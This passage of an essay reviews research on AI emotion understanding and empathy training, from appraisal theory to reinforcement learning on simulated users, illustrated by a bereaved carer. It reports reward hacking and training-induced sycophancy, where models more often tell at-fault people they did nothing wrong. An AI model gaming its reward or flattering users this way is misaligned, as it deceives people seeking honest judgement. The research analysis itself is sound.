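According to appraisal theory, an emotion follows from how a person judges an event: whether it helps or harms her goals, whether she expected it, and how far she can control it. *Emotionally Aligned?* (Hota, Zhang and Jokinen) gives the example of a championship that saddens one fan and delights another because they wanted different teams to win. One influential version of the theory defines 22 emotions this way, including hope, which comes from expecting something one wants.

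Applied to Maria, an appraisal might look like this:

| What Maria judges | How it bears on her goals and expectations | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The nursing is over | She wanted rest and had expected many more months of work | Relief |
| Her mother is dead | She wanted her mother to live, and nobody can undo the death | Grief |
| She feels relieved | She wants to be a loving daughter, and believes that loving daughters don't feel relief | Guilt |
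| Her friend says "at peace" | She wants people to know how hard those months were, and the friend could have asked | Anger |

Maria feels guilty about her own relief, so a system that judged only outside events would miss the guilt. The table also implies that if she came to believe that loving daughters often feel relieved, her guilt should ease, but not her grief.

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, review computer models of how people reason about each other's emotions. Such reasoning can go from an event to a feeling, from a feeling back to a cause nobody saw, or from a feeling to what the person believes or wants. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a detailed model of the first kind, using a television game. Two players secretly choose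 to split or steal $100,000. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The model predicts a player's feelings in three steps:

1. It infers what the player wants and believes from his choice, by calculating which wants and beliefs would have made that choice sensible. The wants include money, fairness and a good reputation.
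2. It compares the result of the game with what he wanted, what he expected, and what might have happened instead.
3. It turns these comparisons into predictions of 20 emotions, including relief, guilt and envy, using a formula learned from people's own predictions.

To see how the first step might work for Maria, suppose an observer can't tell whether she nursed her mother only out of duty or also because she wanted the time with her, and considers both equally likely. Maria once turned down a free weekend carer. Perhaps there is a 70% chance that she would do that if she wanted the time, and a 20% chance if she acted only out of duty. Then:

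probability that she wanted the time = (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.78

The observer should now expect more grief than before. These numbers are also invented, but anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can see which number to dispute. That is hard to do with a language model's answer.

Houlihan's team found that players' concern for fairness or reputation affected the predictions for nearly every emotion, and that their interest in money alone could not explain what observers expected them to feel. But the model reproduces observers' expectations, and nobody checked whether the players felt those emotions. If observers are wrong about people who get cheated, the model will be wrong in the same way. Houlihan and colleagues also cite a study that used people's own reports of their emotions. A simple program used human ratings of 25 appraisals of each event, such as who caused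 it. It picked the reported emotion from 14 options for 51% of 6,000 real events, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

The game also has only a few plausible motives, which the researchers could list in advance. Nobody could list all the plausible motives in six years of Maria's life. A language model might suggest possible goals, and an appraisal model might then be used to infer what follows from each. Hota and colleagues recommend this kind of combination. Their evidence comes from a 2025 test in which models and people rated the emotions in 11 short stories. For seven basic emotions, the ratings of four open models accounted for 60% to 68% of the variation in people's ratings. For anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, their figure fell to between 18% and 37%, though GPT-4o reached 61%.

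The models' typical error was smaller on the second set (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 or 0.09), so the apparent weakness with subtle feelings may not be real. People's ratings of those four emotions may have varied less, leaving less variation to account for. The test also didn't include a language model with an appraisal model attached, so it can't show whether the combination would help.

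### Practising on simulated people

Developers can let a model learn from experience instead of giving it a theory. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. For empathy, the score can come from a second model that plays a person in trouble.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, created such simulated people at the Chinese company Tencent, at first only to test other models. Each has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model under test, the simulator takes three steps:

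1. It reasons about how the reply would make this person feel and writes out her private thoughts.
2. It raises or lowers her emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
3. It writes her next message to fit her new mood and her hidden intention.

A model's result is the average final emotion score over 100 conversations. In spring 2025, when DeepSeek-V3 played the people, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranked first of 18 models, with a score of 79.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.9, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8.

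The emotion scores correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships between counsellors and clients. But DeepSeek-V3 also filled in the questionnaire, using private thoughts it had written itself. In a better check, four people read 100 moments from the conversations and said whether the person's mood should go up or down. The simulator's changes matched the majority's answer 90% of the time. This supports the direction of the changes, as judged by observers, but the check didn't test their size.

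Two months later the same laboratory turned the test into a training method. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, talk to simulated people in 500 scenarios for up to ten turns each. A conversation ended early if the emotion score fell to zero. The reward was:

reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

Training raised the test score of the version of the model that wrote out its reasoning before each reply from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of much larger models. The share of its conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and its results in mathematics hardly changed. The version that didn't write out its reasoning reached 61.7 on the test. During training, the model came to use more praise and more of what the researchers call deep empathy, which includes responding to the hidden intention.

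DeepSeek-V3 played the people in both the training and the test. If it wrongly portrays bereaved carers as liking praise, a model trained this way will learn to praise them and score higher for it. The score of 79.2 shows that the model got much better at cheering up DeepSeek-V3's characters, but those characters may not respond as real people would.

An outside audit suggests that a model can get better at cheering up simulated users without following their feelings more closely. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) ran 480 conversations with difficult simulated users, including some who demanded unconditional agreement. The reasoning version of the RLVER model scored 0.963 for the final outcome, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and detected hidden intentions more often. But it did not differ significantly from the untrained model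 on a separate measure of how well it tracked the user's emotional state. The auditors warn that they tested only visible behaviour with one family of simulators, so the results don't settle what the model represents internally.

### Better practice partners

Practising on guarded people may not be the best way to prepare a system to talk to someone like Maria, who jokes and changes the subject. When Wang's team made the simulated people more reserved and harder to please, training worked less well. On a version of the test with similarly guarded people, the model trained with them scored 44.7, while the model trained with easier people scored 59.6. This may be because a weak model rarely gets a good reaction from guarded people, so it has little to learn from.

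Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, therefore adjusted the difficulty during training. They varied how readily simulated people confided, how strongly they expressed distress, and how far they trusted the model, which gave 24 combinations. The model practised most on combinations where it succeeded about half the time:

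value of practising = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

A combination the model handles half the time gets a value of 1, and one it handles 90% of the time gets 0.2. The full method also favours combinations the model has rarely tried. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Tencent test from 53.9 to 79.2, compared with 72.0 for the same amount of RLVER-style training. Three people who didn't know which system had produced which conversation rated the new system 3.5 out of 4 for overall support, the RLVER-style system 3.0 and the untrained model 2.3.

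In one example, a young illustrator's partner dismisses her work. The RLVER-style model agreed that he had chosen to ignore her, which made her angrier, and her score fell from 40 to 10. The new model responded to her wish to be taken seriously as an artist, and her score rose to 98. This is a more useful response than agreement. But the illustrator is another character played by DeepSeek-V3, and the human raters judged the conversations without taking part in them. The new model also chose the same type of support as a set of reference replies only 18.1% of the time, hardly more than the untrained model's 17.6%.

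Other researchers are trying to make the simulated people more lifelike. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust separately, and is instructed not to let a single nice line change either very much. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on real people's histories. A judge model rewards the simulator when its message is hard to distinguish from something the real person could have written. This worked better than training it to match the person's actual message, in both chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions. Such a simulator might learn that Maria jokes when somebody mentions the last few months, but it could still be wrong about what she feels when she does, because the reward depends only on the text.

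### Simulated people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

Even lifelike simulated users can teach a model the wrong lesson if they reward the wrong responses. In RLVER, 24.6% of simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied this share from zero to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same. They gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Half of the writers had been at fault.

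The original model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong, without mentioning any fault of theirs. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training. Across the runs with at least RLVER's usual share of these users, it rose by 11 points for writers who had asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for writers who hadn't.

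One might think that training had made the models worse at telling who was at fault. To check, the researchers used a measure from signal-detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of blameless writers cleared) − z(share of at-fault writers cleared)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. The original model cleared 61% of blameless writers and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives 0.28 − (−0.41), or about 0.7. A model that cleared 75% and 50% would also score about 0.7, because it would distinguish between the two groups equally well but be more lenient with both. Training had roughly this effect, leaving the models at least as good at distinguishing between the groups but more likely to clear writers in both.

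If Maria asked such a model to tell her honestly whether she had been unfair to her friend, it might be more likely to say she hadn't, because other people had wanted to hear that they weren't at fault. Common tests would not reveal this. Scores on EQ-Bench 3 showed no pattern related to the share of validation-seekers. A standard measure of validation showed none either, because it also counts warm replies that mention the writer's fault.

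When none of the simulated users wanted validation, the main model judged at-fault writers blameless about as often as before training. Learning from users' reactions therefore doesn't have to make a model more lenient, and the effect depends heavily on which users it learns from. The experiments used mainly one small model and one family of simulators, and nobody has repeated them with real users. But five of six usable empathy-trained models released by other groups also judged at-fault writers who asked for honesty blameless more often than the models they were built from did.

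### Knowing someone for longer

The model has no history with any of these simulated people and talks with each for about ten turns, while Maria's brother can draw on decades of phone calls. A chatbot could keep a record of past conversations, but it would then have to find what matters in that record.

*LongEmotion* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2025) tests whether models can handle emotional material in long texts. In one task, the model must identify the emotion in a short passage hidden among unrelated passages from books, in texts averaging about 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 got 74% right and GPT-4o 50%. In another task, every passage but one expresses the same emotion, and the model must find the exception. GPT-5 managed this 23% of the time, and no model exceeded 25%.

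A common remedy is retrieval, in which a program cuts the text into chunks, ranks them by how similar in meaning they are to the question, and gives the model the best matches. This raised GPT-4o's score on the hidden-passage task from 50% to 61% but lowered the much smaller Qwen3-8B's score. In another version, a second model adds notes on the emotions in each chunk. With these notes, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48% to 63%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 61%.

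Finding an emotional passage among unrelated pages is very different from knowing someone, because almost everything in Maria's record is related. When she asks about selling the house, a search by similarity will find what she has written about houses, prices and estate agents. But it may miss her remark last spring that the mornings feel pointless, which might better explain her reluctance. Keeping summaries instead of full conversations can also introduce errors. GPT-5's summary of a counselling report mentioned slapping, which was not in the report. If a chatbot stored a mistake like that in its summary of Maria, it could misread her for months.

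*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* criticises existing tests of emotional support for relying on short, fixed dialogues. LongEmotion uses longer texts, but they are also fixed, and it doesn't follow one real person over time.

A system could also learn which parts of a person's history bear on a particular kind of question. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tried this with the Twin-2K-500 survey data, asking whether people would buy a product at a given price. A language model first proposed six traits that might matter. For each trait, the system collected each person's relevant survey answers and measured:

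benefit of a trait = accuracy with the relevant answers − accuracy without them

Only two traits remained, restraint in spending and a preference for unusual brands, and together they used seven survey answers. The system then learned a rule for when each trait should affect a prediction. On people and products it had not seen before, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy rose from 57% with the full survey history to 62% with the seven answers. Its accuracy at predicting people's answers when the same questions were asked again later rose from 56% to 63%. Larger models that read the full history did not do detectably better. People gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases, so most of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own consistency remained.

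If seven well-chosen answers work better than hundreds, one of the main difficulties is knowing which answers are relevant. The system learned this from 400 purchase decisions by 20 people, but someone decides only once whether to sell her dead mother's house. A system would have to learn from other people's decisions, which may have depended on different things.

### Systems with feelings of their own

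If people understand each other partly by reusing their own feelings, a machine might understand people better if it did something similar. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. In 2022 Michael Timothy Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama proposed the mirror symbol hypothesis, which applies this idea to AI. A system would use the same internal symbols for its own states and for those states in others. If those symbols also determined what was good or bad for the system, recognising someone else's distress would affect it somewhat as its own distress would.

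The system would also have to distinguish her feelings from its own. Later versions of the proposal address this by having the system represent which events it caused. These arguments are mathematical and philosophical, and there don't seem to be any experiments on whether a system built this way understands people better than an ordinary language model does.

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a partial parallel because the model used the same vectors no matter who was speaking. However, nobody designed them to make Maria's distress bad for the model.

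Even if such a system worked, it might project its own states onto Maria, as people do. If it suffered only while Maria's messages were sad, changing the subject would relieve its distress as much as comforting her would. And if that distress were real, its makers would have caused suffering to improve a product.

### What should the training reward?

The reward matters more than the training method, because a model learns whatever raises its score. If the score comes from users' approval, training will favour replies that make people feel understood, and people can feel understood by a description that fits nearly everyone. More elaborate scores don't remove the problem. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that when a scoring model rated empathy with a single number, training led to severe reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what they were meant to measure. Training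 was more stable when the scoring model compared replies with reference answers and gave a pass or fail.

To train for accuracy, developers could reward correct predictions about real people. Suppose Maria agrees to write a private note each evening about what upset her most that day. Before seeing the note, the system reads her messages and gives a probability to each of several possibilities. For any one of them:

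penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the possibility was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the system has good reason to think there is a 70% chance that the remark about peace upset her most. Its average penalty will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. It therefore does best by stating its real confidence. Because Maria never sees the guesses, it also gains nothing by flattering her.

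This reward would still not teach a system how to talk to Maria. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no single supportive reply is correct, and that the same person may need reassurance, then understanding, then advice. Developers would need a separate standard for judging replies, one that includes honesty. They would also have to decide who may use the predictions, since a system that can predict what upsets Maria could help her brother get her signature.

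The practical obstacle is getting the data from real people. In each full training run by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, the model held 12,800 conversations (32 simulated users, four attempts each, over 100 steps). Maria can't have the same first conversation four times, as a simulated user can. Real people would have to hand over private messages and report their feelings for months, and those messages would contain the secrets of relatives who never agreed to take part. Maria might also change her mind, and although a company can delete her file, it is much harder to remove what a model has already learned from it.

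One compromise could be to collect such records from a few volunteers and use them to check and correct the simulated people, so that most of the practice could still happen in simulation. But the volunteers would probably be people who find it easy to talk about themselves. Maria might not sign up, and the simulated people could then be least accurate for those who hide the most.
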